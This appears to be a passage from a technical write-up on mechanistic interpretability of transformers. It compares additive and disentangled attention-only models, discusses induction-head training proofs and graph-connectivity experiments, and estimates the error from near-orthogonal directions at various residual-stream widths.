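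The proof about training in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* does not apply directly to an additive model, because it starts with all weights at zero. The disentangled model's stream still contains the one-hot or real-valued inputs, so the output matrix has a non-zero gradient and learns first. In an additive model whose embeddings and other weights are all zero, every gradient is zero and training never starts. The paper uses zero as an approximation to small random weights, which do not have this problem.

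### Models of ordinary width

Working language models are far too narrow for the second half of the theorem to apply. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,000 coordinates has too few coordinates to give each token its own, and d_L is larger than the vocabulary size at any depth.

For that reason, evidence about standard models has to come from experiments. *Selective Induction Heads* reports that its constructed model performs as well as disentangled and standard transformers trained from scratch, with similar attention patterns. The mirror descent paper finds that trained transformers match its construction in predictions and attention patterns, and that deeper trained transformers perform about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

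The graph connectivity paper tests a prediction derived from the disentangled model. Two-layer standard transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were nearly perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. According to the theory, they failed because some training graphs had connected nodes more than nine steps apart. Two layers cannot follow such long paths, so training on these graphs favours a shortcut, guessing from the number of neighbours each node has. Standard transformers trained without these graphs also succeeded on the chains. This experiment, rather than the equivalence theorem, supports using the disentangled model as a guide to standard ones.

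The first half of the theorem applies to trained additive models of any width, because each attention-only model translates exactly into a disentangled one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* in effect uses this translation before it introduces its own disentangled model. It trains a standard two-layer transformer without MLPs or normalization, then multiplies the query, key, value and output matrices by the embeddings. The products show how strongly each token or position attends to every other, and the paper calls them a complete description of the model's behaviour. The theorem confirms this, because they are the score and output matrices of the translated model.

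### Near-orthogonality in a wide stream

The same paper compares the disentangled stream with a very wide one, which is the only claim in the table that mentions width. The comparison is reasonable for a wide model with random weights, but it differs from the theorem in two ways.

The first difference is that almost orthogonal directions give only an approximate match if later heads read them as though they were exactly orthogonal. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the stream at one position has four blocks. If both heads attend to single positions, each block contains one token vector and one position vector, which makes eight vectors in total. Suppose that an additive model writes them along eight random directions of unit length in a stream of width D. Two such directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√D. A head that reads one vector by taking its inner product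 with the stream also picks up the other seven, with a typical total error of √(7/D):

| Width D | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 256 | 17% |
| 2,048 | 6% |
| 70,000 | 1% |

The paper's standard model has 32 tokens, 32 positions and a width of 2,048, so its error by this estimate would be about 6%. The theorem's construction needs only 256 coordinates and has no error. The equivalence does not depend on near-orthogonality, because linear independence is enough for an exact simulation.

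The second difference is that heads can write in overlapping directions even when the stream is wide. If the first head's value matrix is the identity, its output lies in the span of the embeddings, however wide the stream is. When the value matrices are large and random, as they are before training, a head's output is almost orthogonal to its input, but training may not preserve this.
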